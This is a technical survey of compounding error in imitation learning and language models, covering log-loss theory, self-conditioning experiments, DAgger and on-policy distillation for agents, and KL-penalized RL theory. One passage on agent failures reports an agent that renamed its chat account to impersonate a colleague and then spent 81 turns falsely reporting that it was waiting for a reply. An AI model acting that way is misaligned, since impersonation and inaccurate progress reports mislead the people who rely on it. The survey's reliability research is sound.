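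Suppose training can produce either of two models. Model A is perfect on 999 prompts out of 1,000, but on the remaining one it gives every token of the right answer half the probability it should. For answers of T tokens, its average extra log loss is 0.001 × T × log 2, which is 0.07 for 100 tokens and 0.69 for 1,000. Model B is slightly wrong on every prompt, with an extra loss of 0.3 at either length. Minimizing log loss therefore selects A when answers are short and B when they are long, even though A is perfect on 99.9% of prompts at both lengths. Log loss has no upper limit, so a few long texts to which a model assigns very low probability can outweigh all the others.

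Rohatgi and colleagues measure a model's quality by its squared Hellinger distance from the expert. This distance compares the probabilities that the model and the expert give to whole texts and, unlike log loss, has a fixed maximum. They find that next-token prediction can select a model whose distance is about T times that of the best available model. If the model class can give a correct token a probability of zero, there is no limit on this ratio.

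This growth has a different cause from the growth in the kart example. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (2026) shows that the factor of T can appear even when there is no shift between the texts the model trains on and those it generates. Training on the model's own outputs may therefore not remove it.

The data contains enough information to avoid the problem. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that a statistical method called the rho-estimator achieves an error within a constant factor of the best available model's. It compares candidate models on whole texts, using a score with a fixed maximum. But it has to search over pairs of models at once, which is impractical for large networks.

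Practical repairs achieve less:

- **Changing the loss for each token.** Any method that adds up separate losses for each token still has a worst-case factor proportional to T. The proof also covers some interactive methods, such as forward training. However, the best model's error in this example is only 2^(−T), so even T times that is negligible. The result for ordinary log loss doesn't have this weakness.
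- **Using the teacher's probabilities.** In distillation, the developer can often see the probability that the teacher gave each token. Mixing a little of it into the student's probability when computing the loss limits the penalty for any one token. This prevents the unlimited failures but leaves a factor of roughly T.
- **Predicting blocks of tokens.** Learning K tokens at a time can reduce the factor to about T/K. Rohatgi and colleagues proved this for a simplified model with a two-token vocabulary, and the computation needed grows very quickly with K.

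They also showed that, for simplified language models, no fast algorithm can bring the factor close to a constant, assuming a standard cryptographic problem is hard. Their proof doesn't rule out intermediate factors such as √T. These are all worst-case results, so they don't show how much error a particular language model accumulates.

### Continuous actions

A robot's actions are often continuous quantities, such as the angle of a joint, which a learner can't realistically predict exactly. The learner can be very close to the expert's action at every step and still never match it, in which case ε = 1 and the bounds above are useless.

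In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that with continuous actions, errors can grow exponentially even in systems that look easy to control. Their systems are stable, meaning that the effect of a nudge to the robot dies away exponentially, both when the robot receives no commands and when the expert is in control. The learner's policy is smooth, and any randomness in it is the same in every state. In the worst case, the learner's error in use over T steps is still at least about 1.05^T times the smallest error achievable on the expert's data, until it reaches a fixed ceiling. That factor is about 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200.

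The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert. Each expert's corrections stabilize its own system but would destabilize the other, and the demonstrations don't contain enough information to tell the systems apart. A policy that sends no commands would be safe in both, but it wouldn't imitate either expert. Any smooth policy that imitates well on the demonstrations makes small deviations grow in at least one of the systems.

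*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyzes two common practices in robotics that avoid compounding error. In action chunking, the policy predicts several actions and carries them all out before observing the state again. It can't react to its own errors during a chunk, so the system's natural stability has time to damp them. If the system is stable without commands and the chunks are long enough (they can still be quite short), the total squared error is at most a constant times the training error, regardless of the horizon.

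Simchowitz and colleagues proved that when a system is unstable without control, any algorithm that learns only from ordinary demonstrations has exponentially growing error in the worst case. Zhang and colleagues change the demonstrations by adding random noise to the expert's actions as the robot carries them out, while recording the actions the expert intended. The recordings then show how the expert recovers from small deviations, much as Pomerleau's synthetic images did. For smooth systems that the expert keeps stable, training on an equal mix of noisy and ordinary runs limits error growth to a factor of about T.

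Their experiments fit this account. On a simulated task in which a robot arm hangs up a tool, carrying out several actions at a time (chunking) greatly raised the success rate. Predicting several actions but carrying out only the first helped much less. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that isn't stable without control, chunking performed very badly. Adding noise to the demonstrations worked about as well as DAgger on HalfCheetah, even though the expert never saw what the learner did.

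### Which assumptions fit language models

In the first five rows of the table below, the growth rate is for the number of demonstrations needed to keep the total extra cost fixed. The last column is a judgment about language models that doesn't follow from the theorems alone.

| Assumption | Growth with T | Does it plausibly hold for a language model? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rule for each step, unknown environment | T² | No. A transformer uses the same weights at every position. |
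| Separate rule for each step, known environment | T^(3/2) | No, for the same reason. The environment is known for plain text, but usually not for tools. |
| Shared parameters, log loss, deterministic expert that the model can represent | None if total cost is capped; T if each step has a cost | Partly. The first two conditions hold. People are not deterministic, and a teacher is only if it always picks its likeliest token. |
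| The same, with a stochastic expert | None if total cost is capped; up to T² if each step has a cost | A good fit for people and sampled teachers, if the model is large enough to represent them. |
| Noisy expert whose slips the model should not copy | Exponential once the noise per step is well above 1/T | Plausible for people, and for teachers that make occasional mistakes. |
| Expert that the model can't represent | Error up to about T times that of the best available model, even with unlimited data | Likely for a small student of a large teacher, and for models of all web text. |
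| Continuous actions, smooth policy | Error grows exponentially, up to a ceiling | No. Tokens are discrete. |

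## What experiments show about error growth in language models

The best-known claim about error growth in language models comes from Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, argued that models which write one token after another are "doomed". Let ε be the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of T tokens is then correct with probability

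(1 − ε)^T

which falls exponentially towards zero as answers get longer. (LeCun writes it as (1 − e)^n.) The slide adds that this is not fixable without a major redesign.

Setting the formula equal to one half gives the length at which a model succeeds half the time:

T = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − ε) ≈ 0.69/ε

| Accuracy per step | Length at 50% success |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps |
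| 99.99% | 6,931 steps |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. Although a fixed model is less likely to finish a longer task, small gains in per-step accuracy let newer models complete much longer ones. Going from 99% to 99.9% looks like a tiny gain on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer.

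The formula also doesn't describe compounding error in the strict sense, where one mistake makes the next more likely. It describes the cliff path with the same risk ε at each of T steps, scored by whether the walker survives. The chance of failure is at most Tε, so it grows at most linearly with the number of steps.

### Three assumptions behind the formula

The formula holds only if errors are independent, permanent and equally likely at every token. One version of LeCun's slide, reproduced in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, states the independence assumption explicitly. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) accepts the algebra and treats independence and permanence as the claims to test.

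How much errors compound depends heavily on whether they are permanent. Suppose a model goes wrong with probability 0.01 at each step but, once wrong, repairs the mistake with probability 0.1 at each later step. In the long run it is on track about 91% of the time, whether the task has 1,000 steps or 100,000. Without repair, its chance of still being on track after 1,000 steps is about 1 in 23,000. A reply in the LessWrong discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* objects that a model that reasons in writing can reach a wrong answer, revise it and end up right, so the probability of error can go down as well as up.

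That shows repair is possible, but not that it is common. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, reports that models correcting themselves without outside feedback often fail to improve and sometimes get worse. In one comparison it covers, GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own errors, while a much stronger model corrected only 16.7%. The stronger model's errors may have been harder to correct. These are old models, and later ones that learned long reasoning through RL could well behave differently.

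The third assumption is the least plausible for ordinary text, where many tokens could be swapped for a synonym without harm. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, propose splitting the T tokens into k key tokens, which depend on distant context, and the rest, which are nearly determined by grammar and nearby words. The probability of a correct answer is then roughly

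(1 − ε_key)^k × (1 − ε_other)^(T − k)

One cited measurement found that about 9% of tokens in natural text are key. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer has about 90 key tokens, and the model can fail at each one. If it has an independent 1% chance of error at each key token and makes no errors elsewhere, it gets the answer right about 40% of the time.

But if k stays at 9% of T, success still decays exponentially, only more slowly. Avoiding exponential decay requires k to grow more slowly than T. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that it does, and that it may even stop growing once the main facts of an answer are settled. They fitted no curves to test this, and the growth of k must vary by task. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) illustrates this variation with two extremes. Finding a single fact in a long text stays easy over thousands of tokens, whereas nearly every step of a long multiplication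 is a hard decision, so accuracy collapses as the numbers get longer.

### Adding numbers for a hundred turns

Sinha and colleagues built a task in which every step matters and none requires planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns integers between −99 and 99 to five-letter words. At each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, without letting them reason first.

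All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Even so, the best of them, Qwen3-32B, completed fewer than half its runs without a mistake by turn 15. Larger models lasted longer. In every model, though, accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on. (Sinha and colleagues scored each update from the model's own previous total, so one wrong total didn't make all later turns count as wrong.)

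Accuracy might be falling because the context gets longer, which could make lookups harder whatever it contains, or because the model's earlier errors cause new ones. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

Even with a fully correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting value, so length alone lowers accuracy somewhat. The drop was smaller for bigger models, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. But accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Increasing model size did not reduce this effect.

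This is direct evidence of compounding error, because only the errors in the history changed. It resembles Kääriäinen's sequence labeler, whose wrong labels led to more wrong labels. But the cause may differ from the one in the kart example. The kart went wrong in unfamiliar states where it had learned nothing useful. A language model has been trained on plenty of text containing errors, and has probably learned that bad arithmetic tends to be followed by more bad arithmetic. Self-conditioning would then be a result of imitating that text well, which is similar to the explanation Sinha and colleagues offer.

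Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models trained with RL to reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because RL rewards correct answers over continuing the pattern. It may also be because these models work out each turn afresh, since their reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers and the system deletes old reasoning from the context. Removing the earlier history also reduced self-conditioning in models without this training, which is some evidence for the second explanation. Asking a model to check its answers helped only partly.

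Reasoning also greatly increased how many additions a model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could not do even four. Its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, did more than 100, Claude 4 Sonnet did 432 and GPT-5 did 2,176. Under the constant-error formula, GPT-5's result implies about one error in 10,000 steps. These are 2025 models, and a short program would do the task perfectly, so the results are useful mainly for showing how small ε can get.

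*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) follows up with the same Qwen3 family and measures several parts of a task within each run. A counter that the model wrote down and increased by one at each step stayed accurate where the running sum had failed. Inserting extra blocks of text disrupted this counter far more than the processing of the current item. The fragile part therefore seems to be what the model has to carry from one step to the next.

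### A longer task can be harder from the start

Most studies infer error growth from how success falls with task length, which assumes that the start of a long task is as hard as a short task made of the same steps. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested this assumption by giving two open reasoning models the same problem at two lengths. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the steps the two versions shared.

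Errors later in the run can't have caused the drop. The longer versions also had longer lists in the prompt, which seem to explain most of the drop in one model and about half in the other. So some of what looks like error growth comes from the problem being bigger.

The same difficulty affects a debate about real agents. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need to complete the task. Doubling the length of a task would then square the probability of success. This model fitted data from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. Ord has since changed position and, in a passage Zhao quotes, concludes that failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on".

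Zhao shows that success curves of this kind can't support that conclusion. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per step and the other half 10%. The average risk is 5.5% at the first step. By step 50, nearly all the higher-risk tasks have failed, and the average risk among the remaining tasks is 1.1%, even though the risk within each task stayed the same.

Running each task several times helps because it shows which tasks are hard. According to Zhao, another 2026 analysis corrected METR's data this way and found that failure rates rise during a task. But that result also depends on the same assumption, which Zhao's experiments contradict, at least for their artificial task. It is still unsettled whether the risk of failure rises or falls as real agents work.

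### Mistakes that agents could have undone

Records of failed runs show error growth more directly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

A language model annotated 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. The error that led to failure typically entered about 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. This pattern fits a lack of repair, but the sample included only failed runs. Runs in which an agent noticed its mistake and recovered would mostly be missing, so the figures don't show how often agents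 recover.

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) found that agents that chose one step at a time rarely succeeded after an early mistake, while agents that looked ahead and compared possible continuations recovered wherever the first mistake occurred. The environments were deterministic and allowed recovery, so the step-by-step agents failed because of their policy. These tasks were like LOOP in the earlier theory, where an agent can get back on course after a mistake, rather than CLIFF.

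Even with the full record of a run, strong models have trouble finding the step where it went wrong. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) asked six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, to identify that step. On software engineering runs, the two open-weight models named the exact step less than 20% of the time, and the proprietary models had similar trouble. Judging whether a run had failed at all, which is the only judgment RL needs, was much easier.

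### On-policy distillation

Researchers who work on text generation usually call distribution shift "exposure bias". Sinha and colleagues note that researchers proposed RL as a remedy as early as 2015. On-policy distillation is a newer remedy that still uses a teacher model.

Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation*, trace it to two methods, MiniLLM and GKD, which first appeared in 2023 and reached a major conference in 2024. The teacher grades each token of the student's answer by how likely it would have been to write that token itself. In the simplest current version, the score is

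log π_teacher(token) − log π_student(token)

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the score is −2.3, and the update makes the token less likely. If the teacher instead gives it 0.8, the score is +0.47. The score has the same role as the advantage in GRPO, except that each token gets its own. The negative of the score, averaged over the student's outputs, is the KL divergence between student and teacher.

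The early methods compared the teacher's and student's probabilities for the entire vocabulary at each position. This takes too much memory for long reasoning, so recent versions score only the token that the student wrote. Training can then become unstable, because a token with almost no probability under the teacher gets a very large negative score, and a few such tokens can dominate an update. Xing and colleagues use the normal score where the token is plausible under the teacher's probabilities, and elsewhere train the student towards the teacher's most likely alternatives. With some teacher-written openings added, this raised a 1.5-billion-parameter student's average on three mathematics benchmarks from 46.8% to 49.9%.

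By 2026 on-policy distillation had become a standard production step. Lambert describes a recipe in which a developer starts from one fine-tuned model, trains a separate specialist for each domain with RL, and then distills all the specialists into a single student that learns from its own outputs. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash introduced this multi-teacher version, and DeepSeek V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra and recent GPT models also use it. Its main attraction is that teams can improve each specialist separately, so its popularity is weak evidence that exposure bias was a serious problem. Some developers instead merge the specialists off-policy, using SFT on their outputs, as *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) reports for Step 3.5 Flash and Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1.

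### DAgger for software agents

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) applied the older remedy, DAgger, almost unchanged. The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 coding model. The task was to fix real bugs in software repositories, with each fix checked by unit tests.

Each DAgger step here is a whole turn, so either the student or the teacher writes each command from start to finish. This keeps each command coherent, which mixing by token might not. The teacher's share of the turns, β, falls towards zero during training. A second version switches once from student to teacher, as in AggreVaTe, but still trains on the teacher's actions rather than on recorded costs.

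The table gives the percentage of problems solved on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues. Li and colleagues could run 466 of its 500 tasks.

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| GRPO | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| SFT on successful teacher runs | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| AggreVaTe-style | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| DAgger-style | 27.3 | 29.8 |

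The GRPO row is not a fair test of RL, because those models trained on only 293 tasks, compared with 2,338 for the others. Among the rest, plain SFT produced most of the improvement. It added 11.7 points for the 4B student, and moving to DAgger added another 4.4. Part of the gain from SFT came from getting the student to submit a fix at all, which the untrained student did on only 52% of tasks and the SFT model on 98%. With 466 tasks, chance alone gives each score a standard error of about two points, so DAgger's lead over on-policy distillation is encouraging but uncertain.

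Li and colleagues also measured distribution shift directly, as the KL divergence between student and teacher on situations the student had reached. Under SFT it fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued, while under DAgger it stayed near 0.10. The theory predicts this pattern, since SFT keeps improving the student only on situations the teacher reached.

The main training methods differ in who produces the situations and who supplies the actions to learn from:

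| Method | Whose states? | Whose labels? |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | The teacher's | The teacher's actions |
| RL | The student's | The student's own actions, weighted by reward |
| On-policy distillation | The student's | The student's own tokens, scored by the teacher |
| DAgger | A mixture, increasingly the student's | The teacher's actions |

DAgger trains the student on the teacher's actions, including ones the student might never have tried, whereas on-policy distillation, at least in the version that scores sampled tokens, can only adjust the probability of what the student wrote. DAgger also needs only the teacher's text, so it works with a closed model whose probabilities aren't available. Because the teacher takes many of the actions early in training, a weak student doesn't spend its first runs stuck. After about 3,000 training samples, the DAgger student solved 20% of a 100-task subset,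 compared with 13% for on-policy distillation.

### Can the teacher rescue the student?

DAgger and on-policy distillation both rely on the teacher's guidance in states the student created. In *Backtracking When It Strays*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) warn of a "reversed exposure bias", in which the student's flawed reasoning may be as unfamiliar to the teacher as the teacher's polished work is to the student. They found that as the reasoning got longer, the teacher's predictions on student-written text differed more from its predictions on its own text. If this makes the guidance worse, on-policy training loses much of its value on the long tasks where it should help most.

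In *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer*, Zhao and Yu (2026) tested what happens when a teacher model takes over from a student. They ran an untrained 4-billion-parameter student in three simulated environments and identified the turns where its reasoning differed most from that of a 9-billion-parameter teacher. The teacher then played to the end eight times from each of these states.

| Environment | Student's success (%) | Teacher's success after taking over (%) | Student's failures that at least one of eight takeovers rescued (%) |
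|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 39.9 | 44.2 | 45.2 |
| WebShop (shopping) | 6.1 | 10.2 | 14.4 |
| ScienceWorld (science experiments) | 18.6 | 27.5 | 51.7 |

Zhao and Yu conclude that the student had not drifted beyond what the teacher could handle, but their results support a weaker claim. The teacher did better than the student in every comparison, but usually by a few points, and it still failed most of the time. When the teacher acted alone from the start on separate test tasks, it succeeded 63% of the time in ALFWorld and 34% in WebShop. The student's mistakes may have caused some of the gap between these rates and the teacher's success from the selected states, but those states could also come from harder tasks, and the teacher had fewer turns left. The last column is also a generous measure of the teacher's help, because the student might have rescued some runs itself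 with eight more tries.

Their second and stronger result came from retraining the teacher. Students trained by on-policy distillation often ran out of turns because they kept looking around. The teacher's scores did little to discourage this, since one more look is a reasonable next action when judged by itself. Zhao and Yu therefore showed the teacher one of its own completed takeovers and recorded how its scores changed. They then trained a copy of the teacher to give those revised scores without seeing the takeover. With the new teacher, the 4B student's success rate rose from 65.8% to 81.9% in ALFWorld and from 34.6% to 55.9% in WebShop. The method worked even when the original teacher was the same 4B model as the student.

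So in these environments, poor labels limited the student more than unreachable states did. This is evidence against one use of the compounding-error explanation, which attributes the failures of on-policy distillation to drift beyond the teacher's competence. It isn't evidence against the original theory, because u in DAgger's guarantee is small only if the teacher can rescue a run.

*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found a different result in a mathematics takeover test, in which a teacher continued solutions that a weaker student had begun. The teacher's accuracy fell rapidly toward the student's own as the student's part got longer, though some fall is inevitable because a teacher that receives a finished solution can't change the answer. In a related experiment with a 0.6-billion-parameter student and a 4-billion-parameter teacher, training on only the first 30%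 of each answer worked about as well as training on all of it, while the student learned very little from training on the last 30%.

The two results may both be right. In a simulated house, a misplaced object can be picked up again, and the next observation shows where it is. An error in a written solution stays in the context, and the teacher has to detect it from the text alone. The value of labels on the student's own states would then depend on the task, as u does in the theory. Wang, Yan and colleagues' remedy fits this view. When the student makes an error, their method has the teacher continue from the last correct step, then adds the correction after the error so that the student learns to recover. This improved reasoning scores by about 3% on average.

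### Well-tuned imitation catches up

Xie and colleagues challenge the practical case for on-policy training. They compared SFT, on-policy distillation and two intermediate methods on four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They used one set of teachers for mathematics, instruction following and agent tasks, and another for three agent environments, where compounding error should be most visible. They trained SFT only on the teachers' successful runs and tuned the learning rate separately for each method.

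All four methods reached nearly the same accuracy on the skills being taught. On-policy distillation used 15 to 23 times as many GPU-hours for training as SFT. Xie and colleagues also reran four published comparisons that had favored on-policy distillation, and its advantage shrank in every one when SFT trained on successful runs with a suitable learning rate. Changing only the learning rate moved SFT's validation score by up to 11.3 points, more than twice DAgger's 4.4-point lead over SFT in Li and colleagues' 4B experiment.

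If compounding error were a large part of why SFT-trained agents fail, training them on their own states instead of the teacher's should have helped more than it did. Foster and colleagues' theorem makes this result less surprising, because it shows that behavior cloning avoids the quadratic growth when the learner can represent the expert. Every teacher in the main comparison had started from the same checkpoint as the student, so the student could almost certainly represent each one. A student may not be able to represent a larger, unrelated model. Yet when Xie and colleagues tried larger teachers, SFT still passed on most of the teachers' gains, more than on-policy distillation did.

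SFT did weaken the models' other abilities. In the mixed setting, the 8-billion-parameter SFT model lost an average of 3.0 points on benchmarks outside the teachers' domains, compared with 0.8 for on-policy distillation. In the agent setting, SFT lost 2.0 points, while on-policy distillation gained 0.6. For these models, the clearest benefit of training on the student's own outputs was that it preserved other abilities, which is different from stopping errors from growing.

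## What theory says RL can reach from a base model

Unlike SFT and DAgger, RLVR has no teacher to supply good answers, so the model has to find them itself. Theory about what the model can find this way covers two separate questions: which policy would score best under the training objective, and how many samples it takes to find that policy.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Take a single prompt. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the base model gives to answer y, and r(y) the reward for that answer. RL with a KL penalty looks for the policy π that maximizes

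(average of r(y) over answers from π) − β × KL(π, π₀)

where β sets how strongly the objective discourages drift from the base model. (This β has nothing to do with the expert's share of control in DAgger.) The solution is

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof:

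1. By the definition of KL divergence, the objective is β times the average, over answers from π, of r(y)/β + log π₀(y) − log π(y).
2. The first two terms add up to the logarithm of π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β), which is log π*(y) + log Z.
3. The objective therefore equals β log Z − β × KL(π, π*).
4. Z doesn't depend on π. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the maximum is at π = π*.

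*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, the reward acts as evidence, and π* is the posterior.

With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, the formula multiplies the probability of every correct answer by e^(1/β), leaves the wrong ones alone, and then rescales. If the base model succeeds with probability p, the best policy succeeds with probability

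p e^(1/β) / (1 − p + p e^(1/β))

At β = 0.1, the multiplier is e^10, or about 22,000. A success rate of 1% becomes 220/(0.99 + 220), which is about 99.6%. One in a million becomes 0.022/1.022, or about 2%. Halving β squares the multiplier, which makes a large difference to rare answers:

| Base model's success rate | Best policy at β = 0.1 | Best policy at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.6% | over 99.99% |
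| 1 in 10,000 | 69% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in a million | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.002% | 33% |

### Reweighting is not the same as sharpening

The formula only multiplies probabilities the base model already assigns, so if π₀(y) is zero, π*(y) is also zero. Formally, then, RL with a KL penalty reweights the base model.

This settles little, because any policy is a reweighting of any other that gives positive probability to the same answers. With the reward β log(π(y)/π₀(y)), the formula turns π₀ into any such policy π. The formula also treats each prompt separately, whereas a network uses the same weights for all of them. An update on one question changes the model's answers to others, including questions on which it has never earned a reward.

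*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) defines sharpening as any process that shifts a model towards responses with a higher "self-reward", a score from the model itself, such as the probability it gives to the whole response. Sharpening uses no outside checker, but it can still help because the response with the highest self-reward may be hard to generate.

Suppose a model begins an answer with token A 60% of the time and with token B 40% of the time. After A, it spreads its probability evenly over ten continuations, so each of those answers has a probability of 6%. After B, it always continues in the same way, so that answer has a probability of 40%. Picking the likeliest token at each step leads to one of the 6% answers, although the model's favorite answer begins with B. "Hidden knowledge" is the paper's term for good responses that a model rates highly but can't easily produce.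 (Power sampling, which draws whole answers in proportion to a power of their probability, is a way to sharpen a model without training it.)

A checker can do more than sharpen. If a model gives a wrong answer 70% of the time and the right one 30%, sharpening makes the wrong answer more common, while RLVR makes the right one more common. Raising an answer's probability from one in a million to 2% isn't sharpening either, since the model almost never gave that answer to begin with.

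### When every sample fails

The formula describes the ideal end of training, but reaching it requires sampling some correct answers. A GRPO group gives no gradient if every answer in it fails. If each answer is correct with probability p, this happens to a group of K answers with probability (1 − p)^K. *I-SDPO* (2026) calculates that with K = 16, about 18.5% of groups fail entirely at p = 0.1 and 2.8% at p = 0.2. At p = 0.001, the share is 98.4%.

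Groups in which every answer is right give no gradient either. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) counts these and the all-wrong groups, and derives the success rate below which most groups give no gradient, about 4.2% with 16 answers per group. At the worst point of one training run, 85% of groups had no gradient.

On a hard problem, the optimal policy can therefore be much better than the base model and still be hard to find by sampling. If the base model solves a problem once in a million attempts, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 solves it 2% of the time, but the base model has to write a million answers, on average, before the checker accepts one.

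Failures do contain some information. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) replaces GRPO's advantage with a fixed +1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones. When every answer in a group is wrong, training then makes those answers less likely, and the paper proves that, on average, this raises the chance of at least one success in a group. But making 16 wrong answers less likely gives little guidance when there are billions of others, and the average push toward correct answers shrinks in proportion to p.

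### The Invisible Leash

Wu and colleagues make the strongest theoretical case that RLVR is confined to what its base model can already do. Their first theorem is that on-policy updates can't discover a correct answer if the base model gives it a probability of exactly zero. It follows that the trained model's pass@k can't exceed the base model's as the number of attempts grows without limit. But as they acknowledge, softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero, so neither result rules anything out for a language model.

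They therefore turn to answers that are possible but very unlikely, with probabilities below a cutoff such as 1 in 10,000. A further theorem limits the probability that such an answer can have after one update. In the notation used here, the limit is

γ + (1 − γ) e^(1/β) (τ + √(2δ))

where γ is the share of deliberate exploration, τ is a small threshold, and δ is the most that the policy before the update can have drifted from the base model, measured by KL divergence. Wu and colleagues conclude that the probability of unlikely answers stays negligible unless γ or τ is large.

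That conclusion depends heavily on the values of β and δ. At β = 0.1, the limit is above 1, and therefore uninformative, unless δ is less than about a billionth. Even at β = 1, δ has to be below about 0.07 for the limit to be informative. The theorem also covers only one update, while training consists of many.

The ideal formula counts against one part of their case. It multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a question by the same factor, so it can't lower pass@k for any k, as a later version of the paper proves. If a trained model solves fewer problems than its base model when both get many attempts, something the formula leaves out must be the cause.

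Finite sampling may be one reason RL can make rare correct solutions less likely. Suppose a problem has two correct solutions, one with probability 5% and the other 0.1%. A group of 16 samples contains the common solution 56% of the time and the rare one 1.6% of the time. Most updates therefore reinforce the common solution, and the rare one can lose probability even though it is correct.

An early version of the paper also stated that RLVR always makes a model's answers less varied, as measured by entropy. The later version gives a counterexample. If a model gives a wrong answer 90% of the time and the right one 10% of the time, reweighting them to 50% each raises the entropy from 0.325 to 0.693.

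### What pre-training contributes

If RL needs the base model to find good answers by chance, the number of samples it needs depends on coverage, the probability that the base model gives to good responses. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) count a response as missed at N if it is at least N times as probable under the distribution that produced the training data as under the model. The coverage profile at N is the share of responses drawn from that distribution that the model misses. For example, a response with probability 0.1 under the data distribution and 0.0001 under the model is missed for any N up to 1,000.

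Chen and colleagues proved that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the best, to work well. For example, if 10% of responses in the data are correct and the coverage profile at N/10 is 0.5%, best-of-N sampling fails to produce a correct response about 5% of the time.

Next-token training improves coverage even though coverage isn't its objective. The log loss is very high when a model gives almost no probability to text that occurs in the data. The model can't make up for this on other texts, because its probabilities have to add up to one. Chen and colleagues' bound on missed responses doesn't grow with the length of the text, whereas KL divergence from the data can grow in proportion to it. Counting mistakes per run instead of per step has a similar advantage in behavior cloning.

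A simplified version of one of their examples shows the difference. Suppose one response in 1,000 is "yes", the rest are "no", and a model trains on 500 examples. There is a 61% chance that none of the examples is a "yes", in which case the model gives "yes" a probability of zero. Its KL divergence from the data distribution is then infinite, even though it misses only 0.1% of responses.

But that 0.1% may be what matters for RL, because if "yes" is the answer to a hard problem, this model will never find it. Chen and colleagues assume that the training distribution already gives good responses to the task a reasonable probability. Their theorem therefore explains how a base model gets its coverage from data, but doesn't address whether RL can extend that coverage.

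Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, link coverage to the cost of RL. Their coverage coefficient, C, is the largest value of π*(y)/π₀(y) over all prompts and answers, where π* is the best policy under the KL penalty. They proved that, in the worst case, any algorithm that learns by sampling from the model has to generate at least on the order of

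min(C, e^(R/β))

answers, where R is the highest possible reward. With a 0/1 reward and β = 0.1, C is about 100 for a problem that the base model solves 1% of the time, and about 21,600 for one it solves once in a million attempts. The second figure is so low because the penalty holds the best policy to a 2% success rate.

Foster and colleagues distinguish the number of answers an algorithm must generate from the number that must be graded. An algorithm that deliberately chooses the answers whose rewards would be most informative can learn from relatively few graded answers even when coverage is poor, but finding those answers takes a lot of computation. They also show that, under additional assumptions, exploring step by step makes the amount of computation depend on coverage of single tokens instead of whole answers.

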